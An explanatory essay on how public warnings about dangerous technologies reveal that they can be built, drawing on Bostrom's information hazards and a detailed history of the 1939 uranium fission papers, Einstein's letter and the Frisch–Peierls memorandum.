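# How warnings about dangerous technologies signal that they can be built

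## What a warning reveals besides the danger

Scientists, officials and company heads sometimes warn that a new technology could do enormous harm. To persuade anyone, they usually have to explain that somebody could build it, and often how soon or how cheaply. Readers who want the technology can learn from the same explanation.

A feasibility signal is anything from which a reader learns that a technology can be built, or that building it takes less effort than they had thought. Its recipients are all the people, companies and states that could act on it, whether or not the author meant it for them. Such signals appear throughout the history of nuclear weapons, biological weapons and artificial intelligence. Some recipients started programmes after a warning, others ignored it, and a few held back because of it.

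The best-known case is the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Three Hungarian refugees, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, had persuaded Albert Einstein to alert the president. Einstein (1939) warned that uranium might yield a bomb that could destroy a whole port, and that Germany might already be working on one.

A reader of Einstein's warning about the atomic bomb learns that the bomb would be terrible, that somebody could probably build it, that a state with enemies would want it, and that a rival may have started. Einstein thought it almost certain that a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting nucleus split further nuclei, could be achieved in the immediate future. He thought a bomb was conceivable but much less certain, and that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. His evidence about Germany was indirect.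 The Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines they had taken over, and researchers in Berlin were repeating some of the American work.

The harm a weapon can do is often what makes it useful, so an attacker wants a bomb for the same reason that a port city fears it. But a germ that would spread back to the attacker's own population is just as frightening and much less useful.

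A recent warning about AI similarly covers both the danger and the prospect of building the technology. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, calls for a prohibition on AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The accompanying text mentions possible human extinction and reports that leading companies aim to build such systems in the coming decade. This is weaker evidence of feasibility than Einstein's letter, because a company's stated goal doesn't prove that the company can reach it. A reader may still take the goal as a hint that the companies' engineers think they can.

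### Bostrom's vocabulary

Most of the terms for this problem come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable an agent to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so it doesn't cover a warning that exaggerates how easily somebody could build a weapon, although a government that believed the warning might still spend money on the weapon.

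A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent idea or fact, even one that has long been publicly available.

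Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb, without explaining how it works, can make it more likely that someone will copy it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had made the same point more strongly during the McCarthy years. His *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy* draws an analogy with codebreaking. The most useful thing a codebreaker can know is that a message is not gibberish, which is why people who want to confuse codebreakers mix in meaningless strings of characters. A physicist working on an unsolved problem is similarly unsure whether it has an answer. Once he knows that it does, Wiener thought, he is "some fifty per cent" of the way to finding it. So the one secret the United States might have kept was that an atomic bomb was possible, and it gave that secret away.

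The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and Wiener went too far when he inferred that scientists could repeat the work within a few years "anywhere in the world", because a team that knows the answer exists still has to pay for the factories. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, observe that even with perfect knowledge only large, state-like actors could make nuclear weapons, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software.

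A feasibility signal reveals something about a technology, and it works just as well if the recipient knows nothing about the sender. Despite the similar name, it differs from Bostrom's "signaling hazard", which is the risk that an act reveals some hidden quality of the person who performs it. Serious academics, for instance, may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots because colleagues would think less of them for working on it.

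Bostrom argues that defenders who discuss their fears in public can shorten an adversary's search for ways to do harm. There are countless possible methods, and finding the ones most likely to work would otherwise take a vast search. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a better field to explore than explosives or chemicals. The more accurately defenders identify their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to adversaries.

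Clumsy attempts to keep an idea secret can backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable and look into it harder. Bostrom gives the example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which he calls rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that once a result is out, a public quarrel over whether scientists should have released it spreads it further and shows bad actors which approaches the experts consider dangerous.

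Caution can also make it harder to find out how real a danger is. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they believed existing antitoxins could not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence. This made the toxin harder to obtain, but it also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins, so anyone who had taken the secrecy as proof that the toxin was untreatable would have been wrong.

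During the Second World War, an integral equation that Wiener had helped to solve came up in three separate military projects, and classification rules kept each team from learning of the others' work. He estimated that this secrecy caused a delay of six months to a year, probably more.

Bostrom also worries that research in his own field, existential risks (threats of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects), might do more harm than good, because a person who has a good idea will want to share it. He adds that "one likes to believe" such research reduces risk on balance, a hope he does not argue for at that point. Later, he says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist, since the benefits of knowledge may far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own. His paper does not try to measure how common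 or how serious these harms are. Biosecurity experts interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* series disagree about how far talk of biological threats could inspire malicious actors, and about whether current practice is too cautious or too lax.

### When a signal changes a decision

A simple model helps to show why the same warning can matter a great deal to one recipient and not at all to another. Suppose that a recipient funds a programme when

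p × V > C

where p is the chance of success as the recipient sees it, V is the value of succeeding and C is the cost of trying. The numbers below are illustrative and come from no real programme.

Let V be 1,000 and C be 50. A recipient who puts the chance of success at p = 0.02 expects a return of 20 and does not fund the work. If a warning convinces the same recipient that the chance is 0.10, the expected return rises to 100 and the money follows. The tipping point lies at p = 0.05. Now take a recipient who already stands at p = 0.50. The expected return is 500, the programme already has its money, and a warning that lifts the chance to 0.60 or even 0.90 leaves the decision where it was. (Real programmes come in sizes, so a convinced recipient might still spend more or hurry. The model covers only the decision to start.)

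Lewis and colleagues reach much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that scientists can share easily discovered hazards widely when the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, because such misusers probably know about them already or soon will. But publicity is risky if the likely misusers are many and unskilled, even for facts an expert would find easily, since many of them would never have discovered those facts alone.

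Some warnings change V or C but not p. According to Lewis and colleagues, when states publicly renounced biological warfare in the Geneva Protocol, Japanese officials inferred that the Western powers thought such weapons useful, and Japan went on to develop and use them. The renunciation had given the officials information about the weapons' worth (V). Lewis and colleagues also attribute al-Qaeda's germ-weapons programme, which its leaders discussed in a 1999 letter, to American concern about bioterrorism. A warning can also give information about cost (C). In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a bomb needed about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235, when physicists had been thinking in tons.

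Most weapons also require solving several problems, which limits how much difference one piece of news can make. Lewis and colleagues compare such information to a puzzle piece, which is less hazardous when many of the others are still missing. In the model, suppose that success depends on two independent steps and the recipient gives each a chance of 0.2. Then p is 0.04 and the expected return is 40, too low to justify a programme. A warning that removes all doubt about one step raises p to 0.2 and the return to 200. With four such steps, the same warning would raise p only from 0.0016 to 0.008, and the return would be 8, still far below the cost.

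An example with numbers illustrates Bostrom's search argument. If exactly one of 20 possible routes to a weapon works, a recipient who tries them in random order will need 10.5 tests on average. If somebody points out the right route, the recipient needs only one. A warning that narrows the field to four routes reduces the average to 2.5.

A wrong hint costs its recipient little. Someone who follows it, testing a wrong route first and then the other 19 in random order, will spend 55 on average, only 2.5 more than with no hint. A hint is therefore worth following whenever its chance of being right is better than one in twenty, the odds of a blind pick. This gives defenders a reason to worry even about loose public speculation, at least where tests are cheap.

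To combine the two calculations, suppose that the recipient must find the right route before starting the programme, that p is the chance of success once the route is found, and that the search cost is added to the original 50. At p = 0.10, the expected return is 100. A blind search raises the total cost to 102.5, so the recipient does not go ahead. If the warning points out the route, the total cost is 55 and the recipient goes ahead, even though their estimate of the chance of success has not changed.

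### Feasibility and the fear of a rival

Einstein told Roosevelt in the same letter that a chain reaction was almost certainly possible and that Germany seemed interested. Roosevelt could have acted on it for either reason. Many warnings include evidence both that a technology can be built and that a rival is interested in it, so it is easy to attribute a response to the first when the second caused it.

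The economics paper *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a research race between firms that do not know how hard a project is. When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, a firm learns two separate things. It has fallen behind, which always lowers its chance of winning, but the project may also be easier than it had feared. Choi sums up the second lesson as "If you can do that, why not me?" The trailing firm may slow down or speed up, depending on which effect is larger. The model may also explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation, presumably because announcing it would encourage their rivals.

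Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, call the two forces the encouragement effect and the competition effect. In their model, two competitors must complete two stages, and neither knows at the outset whether the first can be completed. Each grows more pessimistic as they work without success. Suppose a competitor starts at even odds and works alone, without a breakthrough, for twice the average time one would take if the stage were possible. That competitor should then put the chance that it is possible at about 0.12. News that the other has finished the stage raises that chance to 1. If both had known from the start that the stage was possible, the competitor would learn from the same news only that they were behind.

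Drug companies seem to respond to bad news as these models suggest. When a competitor abandons a project in the same market and area of technology, they become much more likely to drop their own, even though the competitor's exit leaves them with fewer rivals.

Applying the models outside commerce requires care, however, because they describe races for a prize, in which a rival's lead discourages those behind. A state that fears an enemy's bomb may speed up instead, because coming second is still far better than having no bomb. In the funding model, such fear raises V, the difference in value between having the weapon and going without. A recipient who has learnt nothing new about the physics keeps p at 0.02, but if fear raises the value of success from 1,000 to 3,000, the expected return rises from 20 to 60, so the recipient pays the 50.

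Bostrom recounts that many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The fear was reasonable at the time but turned out to be unfounded. Richard Feynman later thought that he had been right to join, but wrong to keep working without reconsidering once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and would lose the war. Wiener also thought that the sense of emergency about the Nazis had held so many scientists together. Neither account suggests that these scientists needed a warning to tell them that a bomb might work.

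News of a rival's programme is also evidence that the technology is feasible, since the rival's experts presumably advised that it was worth the money. An official who read in Einstein's letter that Germany had stopped its uranium sales could reasonably take this both as a threat and as a sign that German physicists also thought a bomb might be possible.

### The questions for each case

Three questions therefore apply to every case: what did the recipient already believe, what was new, and what did they do?

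The first question is whether the recipient already believed the technology could be built. Someone already convinced by earlier work could learn little about feasibility from a later warning, however dramatic. Diaries, minutes and letters from before the warning are the best evidence of what the recipient believed. Recollections are less reliable, since people who later built a weapon tend to remember having seen that it was possible.

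Even specialists can disagree about what was new in a paper. In 2001 Australian researchers published an experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, and critics feared that the paper showed how to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Another group at the same institution replied that biologists could have predicted the result. If that group was right, a capable weapons laboratory learnt little from the paper, though a less capable one might have learnt a lot. The controversy might also have brought the idea to the attention of both for the first time.

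Recipients' later actions are the easiest thing to establish but also the easiest to misread, because a programme that began a year after a warning may have started because of a spy, a war or a rival's test. The strongest evidence that the warning contributed is a document in which the recipient names it as a reason, combined with timing that fits. Such documents survive mostly where somebody acted. An official who thought an alarming report was far-fetched and ignored it had no reason to write down why, so the known cases probably overstate how often a warning leads to a programme.

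## The uranium fission papers of 1939

Between January and April 1939, a handful of short papers in scientific journals showed anyone who could follow them that uranium might release energy on a scale no chemical explosive could match. The papers reported results, and most were not meant as warnings. The warnings came from readers, who wrote to officials in Britain and Germany that spring and to President Roosevelt in August.

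Atomic energy was an old idea by then. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces four decades of talk about it. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might only need a detonator, and by 1914 H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs into a novel. But nobody knew how to get the energy out. In 1932 two physicists at Cambridge split lithium nuclei with a particle accelerator. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few particles hit a nucleus that the accelerator used far more energy than the splits released. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine".

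### Why the number of neutrons mattered

An atomic nucleus consists of electrically charged protons and uncharged neutrons. It repels other protons but not neutrons, so even a slow neutron can enter it. When a neutron enters a uranium nucleus, the nucleus sometimes splits into two lighter ones, which repel each other with great force. This process, called fission, releases about 200 million electron volts per nucleus, while a chemical reaction between two molecules releases only a few.

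Fission alone is not enough for a bomb, because someone would have to supply a new neutron to split each nucleus. But uranium has more neutrons for its size than lighter elements do, so the two fragments of a split nucleus start out with too many. In *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, Szilard and Zinn (1939) reasoned that the fragments might emit some of them at once, perhaps more than one per fission. Each of these neutrons could split another nucleus, and the process would then sustain itself.

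Whether it does so is a matter of bookkeeping. Let n be the average number of neutrons that a fission releases, and f the share of them that go on to cause another fission. (The rest escape through the surface or end up in nuclei that absorb them without splitting.) Each fission then leads on average to

k = n × f

further fissions. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. Starting from 1,000 fissions, about 5 are left after fifty rounds at k = 0.9, whereas at k = 1.1 there are more than 117,000.

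The number n therefore determines what fraction of its neutrons a chain reaction can lose and still continue. If n were 1 or less, no arrangement of the material could sustain a chain reaction, because some neutrons are always lost. At n = 2, more than half of the neutrons must split another nucleus. At n = 2.5 the threshold falls to 40 per cent, and at n = 3.5 to about 29 per cent. In early 1939 nobody knew whether n was above zero.

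### From barium to a neutron count

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element with little more than half the weight of uranium. Their paper came out on 6 January. According to Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Hahn had told only his former colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist in exile in Sweden, so even the physicists in his own institute learned of the result from the journal. Within days, they worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The issue reached Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris on 16 January, and his colleague Lew Kowarski, in recollections published by the American Institute of Physics, called it a bombshell. Joliot also worked out independently that the nucleus had split.

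Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch were the first to explain it. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939), they compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid that divides in two when disturbed violently enough, and they calculated that a fission releases 200 million electron volts. They also noticed that the fragments would have too many neutrons, but they expected the excess neutrons to turn into protons inside the nucleus through beta decay, a slower process. Their letter, which *Nature* printed on 11 February, doesn't mention free neutrons or the possibility of a chain reaction, in which one fission causes the next.

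Joliot, Kowarski and Hans Halban supplied the missing evidence in mid-March, with a note in *Nature* reporting that fission releases neutrons. As the historian Spencer Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the experiment was hard because the physicists had to flood the uranium with neutrons to split any of it, then pick out the few new ones. Only one other group, at Columbia University in New York, was then attempting anything similar. There Szilard and Walter Zinn used slow neutrons to cause the fissions, so any fast neutrons they detected had to come from the uranium. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for the neutron source. Once they had the equipment, the experiment of 3 March took one afternoon.

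Szilard feared the results would help Germany build a bomb, so he and a few friends tried to persuade physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to hold back their papers. After Joliot's group declined in early April, the Columbia physicists, who had asked the *Physical Review* to delay their own papers, let the journal print them.

The Columbia group published its papers on 15 April, estimating that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four. The true value is about 2.5, so the French estimate was less accurate. In a *Memorandum* (1939) dated 23 April, Szilard still called it almost certain that the number was about two.

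Weart writes that the French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The estimate implied that a chain reaction could continue after losing about seven neutrons in ten, when the actual limit is six. The year's most persuasive signal was therefore somewhat too optimistic, but the conclusion readers drew from it was correct. In May, in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*, Adler and von Halban (1939) discussed the danger that a system with a high concentration of uranium might explode.

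Knowing how many neutrons each fission released (n) did not settle what fraction of them would cause another fission (f), and even leading physicists could get that wrong. That spring Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson placed uranium in water, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to cause fission. They found that the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and believed this showed that a chain reaction was possible. Another physicist, George Placzek, then pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would absorb more.

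### The readers in Britain and Germany

According to Weart, the French estimate led the British physicist George P. Thomson to warn his government and to begin his own uranium experiments in the meantime.

In Germany, scientists at Göttingen and Hamburg independently wrote to the authorities in the same month. After Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on uranium fission at Göttingen, his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the education ministry about the new source of energy. The ministry passed the letter to Abraham Esau, who was responsible for physics at the Reich Research Council. At Hamburg, the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the army.

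Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, has an English version of Harteck and Groth's letter. They wrote that the latest nuclear physics would probably lead to an explosive "many orders of magnitude more powerful" than any in use, and that the country that used it first would have "an unsurpassable advantage over the others". Einstein, who was afraid of the weapon, would make the same two points that summer. Harteck and Groth were offering the weapon, and they presented the danger to other countries as the reason to pay for the research.

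Harteck later played down even that. Asked in 1967 why he had written, he said that German scientists had no support for pure research and had to go where there was money: "The War Office had the money and so we went to them." Kant finds this opportunistic but typical of the time. It is also a convenient explanation from someone who had offered Hitler's army a superweapon. Still, he plausibly wanted the money, and he could have had both motives. A scientist who needs funds has a reason to tell an army that a weapon is feasible, and the officer who reads the letter has to allow for that.

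The army may have taken an interest in fission before Harteck wrote to it. According to Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, Erich Schumann, head of research at Army Ordnance, responded to the French discovery of neutrons in March by immediately telling his staff to collect everything published on fission, keep in touch with the nuclear physics institutes and prepare a new section for the subject. Kant, however, writes that Army Ordnance had collected such information since Harteck's letter and seemed uninterested at first. The two accounts contradict each other on which came first. By Kant's dates, the army took four months to reply to Harteck, who wrote on 24 April and got a positive answer on 22 August. Army Ordnance already had its nuclear section by then.

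The dates also complicate Weart's account, in which the French estimate of 22 April set off the German letters. 22 April was a Saturday, and Harteck and Groth dated their letter the following Monday. They could have read the new issue over the weekend, but they would have had to be quick. Joos is very unlikely to have done so, because Esau called a meeting of experts in response to his letter, and Popp and de Klerk date that meeting to the same Monday. If that date is right, Joos was probably reacting to the March note, which reported that fission releases neutrons but not how many. This does not weaken the case that the papers prompted the letters, but it does mean that some readers acted once they knew that fission releases neutrons, before they knew the number.

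Esau's meeting set up a working group on nuclear physics, which its members nicknamed the Uranverein, or uranium club. Over the following months he arranged for laboratory equipment, obtained some uranium and had exports of uranium compounds banned. When Einstein told Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines, he was very likely describing the same policy. If so, the papers led Joos to write to his government, his letter led to the ban, and the ban inadvertently gave Washington evidence that the Germans were taking uranium seriously.

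### Flügge's volcano

On 9 June Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at Hahn's institute, published a long article in *Die Naturwissenschaften* on whether nuclear energy could have technical uses. He predicted that a chain reaction in uranium could cause an explosion comparable to a volcanic eruption, and discussed at length whether uranium ore deposits might explode.

Natural uranium cannot explode in this way. Over 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits easily. In a lump of the natural metal, too few neutrons cause further fissions for a chain reaction to start. A material such as very pure graphite can slow the neutrons enough to sustain a reaction, but this produces a reactor, not a bomb. Flügge might have realised this from his own remarks about ore. Rutherford had once reassured a friend that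 if atoms could set each other off, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". Popp and de Klerk say that only Meitner noticed how weak the article was.

Because the prediction was false, it falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. Even so, Karl Becker, the head of Army Ordnance, discussed the article with Esau and the physicist Max Planck, and the new nuclear section opened under Kurt Diebner on 15 June. Six days is too short for the article to have been the cause, and if Popp and de Klerk are right about Schumann, the army had been preparing the section since the spring. Kant gives the article more weight, dating the army's decision to deal with uranium more extensively to August, after Flügge's article.

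A few weeks before the war, Flügge also wrote a simplified version for a newspaper, the *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*, where any party official could read about an artificial volcano. Popp and de Klerk find no sign that it excited the Nazi leadership. They date the first interest in an atomic bomb by any Nazi leader to June 1942, when Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the scientists.

Ten days before the war began, the army pushed Esau aside. It drafted the Göttingen scientists at the core of his group and took their equipment to Berlin. Diebner then summoned leading physicists to a meeting on 16 September and to a larger one on 26 September, which included Werner Heisenberg, whom many considered the best theoretical physicist of his time. The army group is usually called the second uranium club. At its opening, the head of Diebner's department explained that nuclear energy was of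 military interest, including for new weapons, though Kant stresses that the project was not at first a direct bomb programme. Heisenberg was to work out the theory of a reactor. The project never had more than about a hundred scientists, partly because Heisenberg and the army judged that separating enough uranium-235 would take too long to be of use in the war.

The coming of war makes it hard to say what caused the army's involvement. The physics had hardly changed between June and September, but by September controlling any research that might produce weapons had become urgent for the army.

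### The Soviet Union

The link to the papers is weakest for the Soviet Union. Weart says only that news of the French work "may also have played a role" in the start of Soviet research on nuclear energy, perhaps by prompting the letters about uranium that Igor Kurchatov and others sent to the Academy of Sciences around that time.

Soviet physicists had several other ways of learning the same thing. Joliot had written about fission to Abram Ioffe, who directed the main physics institute in Leningrad, and Ioffe's colleagues went over the letter in a seminar. The *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* credits the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Lev Rusinov, along with Fermi and Joliot, with proving that a chain reaction was real through their work on the number of neutrons. A Soviet reader who had measured the neutrons himself, or whose colleague had, would have found little in the French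 paper beyond confirmation. Explaining the Soviet government's later decisions therefore requires other evidence.

### Einstein's letter and six thousand dollars

Physicists had approached the American government well before Einstein did. Szilard gave a detailed account many years later in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, and the editors could check it against dated letters. Soon after the Columbia group saw the neutrons in March, Fermi went to Washington and cautiously explained the matter to a Navy committee, but nothing came of it. One of the Navy's advisers phoned a colleague afterwards to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a fascist. Fermi had left Italy because its race laws threatened his Jewish wife. Szilard tried the Navy again in July, and the same adviser replied that it could hardly support such research but would be glad to hear of any results.

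By then Szilard had calculated that graphite might work where water had failed, and he was worried that Germany would buy Belgium's large stocks of uranium in the Congo. Einstein was a friend of the Belgian queen, so Szilard and Eugene Wigner drove out to Long Island to see him. Einstein had never heard that a chain reaction was possible, but he saw the implications very quickly. This shows that a first-rate physicist could reach July 1939 without thinking of a chain reaction, and needed little explanation to understand it.

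The planned letter to Belgium became a letter to Roosevelt when Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, offered to deliver it. Szilard drafted a short version and a long one because no one knew how much Roosevelt would read about uranium, and Einstein signed the long one.

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt described a bomb that might be too heavy for an aircraft, which was a fair reading of the papers. Everyone was still thinking of tons of natural uranium, and nobody had seriously considered separating a large quantity of uranium-235. The letter was therefore accurate about the chain reaction but misleading about the weapon. If Roosevelt cared how expensive and unwieldy the weapon would be, the letter made it seem less attractive than it should have.

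Sachs did not see Roosevelt until October. The president appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and it met on 21 October. Szilard and his friends had meant to ask only for the government's approval, so that they could raise money from foundations. When the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed, Szilard said that the graphite would cost about $2,000 and that further experiments might bring the total to $6,000. Adamson replied that it was naive to think a new explosive could make much difference to defence, since it usually took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and morale won wars in any case. Wigner said politely that if this was so, perhaps the Army's budget could be cut, and Adamson then told them they could have the $2,000.

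The committee eventually promised $6,000, which arrived in the spring of 1940. From the end of June 1939 until then, nobody in the United States carried out an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

In the funding model, Adamson doubted V, the value of success, rather than p, the chance of it. He didn't think new weapons mattered much, so better physics would not have moved him. He gave way on a sum so small that almost any doubt about his own view would have justified it. A few days earlier, Szilard had asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, which he could have returned undamaged. Its director of research said that he was a gambling man, but not with the stockholders' money, and the company later offered only to sell the graphite. In 1939, the Navy, the Army and a large company all heard from some of the people who knew most about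 chain reactions that one might be possible, and none of them did more than spend a few thousand dollars.

### Would any physicist have seen it anyway?

The physicist Jeremy Bernstein writes in The New York Review of Books that any nuclear physicist who read Hahn, Meitner and Frisch could see that fission might, in theory, release a huge explosive force. If so, experts learned little from the neutron papers.

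According to Badash and colleagues, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb of enormous power had come closer. Flügge's colleagues and Joliot had understood fission within days of reading about barium. By one account, Fermi roughly calculated that winter how big a hole a kilogram of uranium would blow in Manhattan. On 24 February, three weeks before the French note, the American news agency Science Service published a story about an explosive chain reaction that quoted Fermi as saying the possibility was certainly present.

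But physicists could see that a bomb was conceivable without thinking it likely enough to write to a general. When Szilard first asked for secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi put the chance that fission would release neutrons and allow a chain reaction at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Niels Bohr, the most eminent nuclear theorist of the day, strongly doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. According to Badash and colleagues, most nuclear physicists thought that if anyone ever built the weapon, it would be the next generation. These physicists had read everything there was to read, but they lacked a measurement.

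The timing also suggests that the neutron findings prompted people to act. Fission had been public since 6 January and the energy it releases since 11 February, yet Joos, Harteck and Groth all wrote in April, and Thomson made his decision after the French estimate. The Columbia physicists went to the Navy only after they had observed the neutrons themselves. The German march into Prague on 15 March convinced many people that war was coming, and could well account for some of the alarm in Britain and America. It explains much less about why two groups of German academics wrote separately to offer their government a new source of power.

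Even without the French papers, a German laboratory would surely have found the neutrons, though silence on all sides might have delayed it by some months. The Columbia group found them within weeks of the French and without their help, and physicists in Leningrad measured them too. Weart describes a case from the following year in which silence probably caused a longer delay. Fermi and Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, found that it was very few, and reluctantly kept the figure to themselves. Competent German physicists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and gave up on carbon as a material for reactors.

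Joliot's group had argued in April that secrecy was pointless because German and Soviet scientists surely knew about chain reactions already. They were probably right about the scientists. But the German army began to collect the literature only after the group's first note, according to Popp and de Klerk, or only after Harteck had written to the army about what he had read, according to Kant.

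## The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940

At the end of 1939 most physicists still pictured a uranium bomb as tons of the natural metal, which might not explode at all.

The doubt about the explosion concerned the speed of the neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones do. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) explain in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that physicists therefore generally thought a bomb would have to slow its neutrons by mixing the uranium with a light material such as water. Niels Bohr believed that such an explosion would stop at a few thousand degrees, because hot material no longer slows neutrons. Joliot's group also planned to use hydrogen compounds to slow neutrons when it filed a patent on explosive charges in May 1939.

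Rudolf Peierls, a theoretical physicist from Berlin who worked at the University of Birmingham, had meanwhile studied fast neutrons. In October 1939 he published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, but he put no numbers into it. According to APS's *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, any prospect of a weapon must have seemed remote, since physicists had seen fission only with slow neutrons.

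Otto Frisch, who had explained fission with his aunt Lise Meitner, joined the same department that summer. The British classed both men as enemy aliens but let them work on nuclear physics, which seemed less sensitive than radar. Reed recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) that Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen if somebody had a large piece of pure uranium-235. Without uranium-238 to absorb them, fast neutrons might be enough to sustain a chain reaction, and Peierls already had the formula for the critical mass.

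### How a guess became 600 grams

The formula required a cross-section, which measures the chance that a neutron will split a nucleus. Physicists express it as an area, in barns, as if each nucleus were a small target. A uranium nucleus covers about 1.7 barns. Nobody had measured the cross-section for fast neutrons in pure uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940) argued from theory that almost every collision would cause a fission, and assumed a value of 10 barns.

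At 10 barns, a fast neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres through the metal on average before splitting a nucleus. By Peierls's formula, the smallest sphere in which enough neutrons would split a nucleus before escaping had a radius of about 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. Such a sphere would weigh about 600 grams.

The modern values are about 1.2 barns for the cross-section and 46 kilograms for the critical mass, so the estimate of the mass was too low by a factor of more than 75. An error in the cross-section causes a much larger error in the critical mass, because the mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section. If the cross-section is halved, a neutron travels twice as far before it hits a nucleus, so the sphere has to be twice as wide, which makes it eight times as heavy.

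By that rule alone, correcting 10 barns to 1.2 would have raised the answer to about 350 kilograms. The real figure is much lower because Frisch and Peierls also made errors that raised their estimate. They ignored scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus without splitting it. Neutrons bounce several times before they cause a fission, and this zigzag path keeps them inside the metal for longer. Frisch and Peierls also underestimated the metal's density and, slightly, the number of neutrons released per fission.

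Physicists who have rechecked the calculation disagree on whether Frisch and Peierls should have used a lower cross-section. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that 10 barns was far too high but not an unreasonable choice at the time. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, finds it strange that they overlooked a measurement by Merle Tuve in Washington, which implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns. It had appeared in a famous paper by Bohr and John Wheeler that Peierls had cited. Chadwick suspects that they relied instead on a Paris measurement of 10 to 11 barns, which counted every kind of collision in natural uranium. That would fit their belief that nearly every collision with uranium-235 caused a fission.

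Tuve's published figure, a third of the true value, would have misled them more seriously than their own guess, which was eight times too high. Tuve's figure was one twenty-fifth of the value they used, and 25 cubed is more than 15,000, so their method would have given a critical mass of over nine tonnes of an isotope that nobody could yet separate in more than microgram amounts. They would probably have dropped the idea, whereas their guess led them to the right conclusion about feasibility. In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum*, Reed (2024) calls their critical mass far too low but their analysis fundamentally sound.

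### A warning and a proposal

Frisch and Peierls wrote a short summary for officials and a technical appendix. They explained that a bomb could match 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city, and that its radioactivity might kill people several miles downwind. They added that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it.

Frisch and Peierls put the critical size at about a pound, whereas Einstein had told Roosevelt that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. They called the cost "certainly not prohibitive" but admitted in the same sentence that they had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate it. In the appendix, they estimated that about 100,000 separating tubes, of a type developed by the German chemist Klaus Clusius, would yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six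 days and 46 kilograms would take fifteen months.

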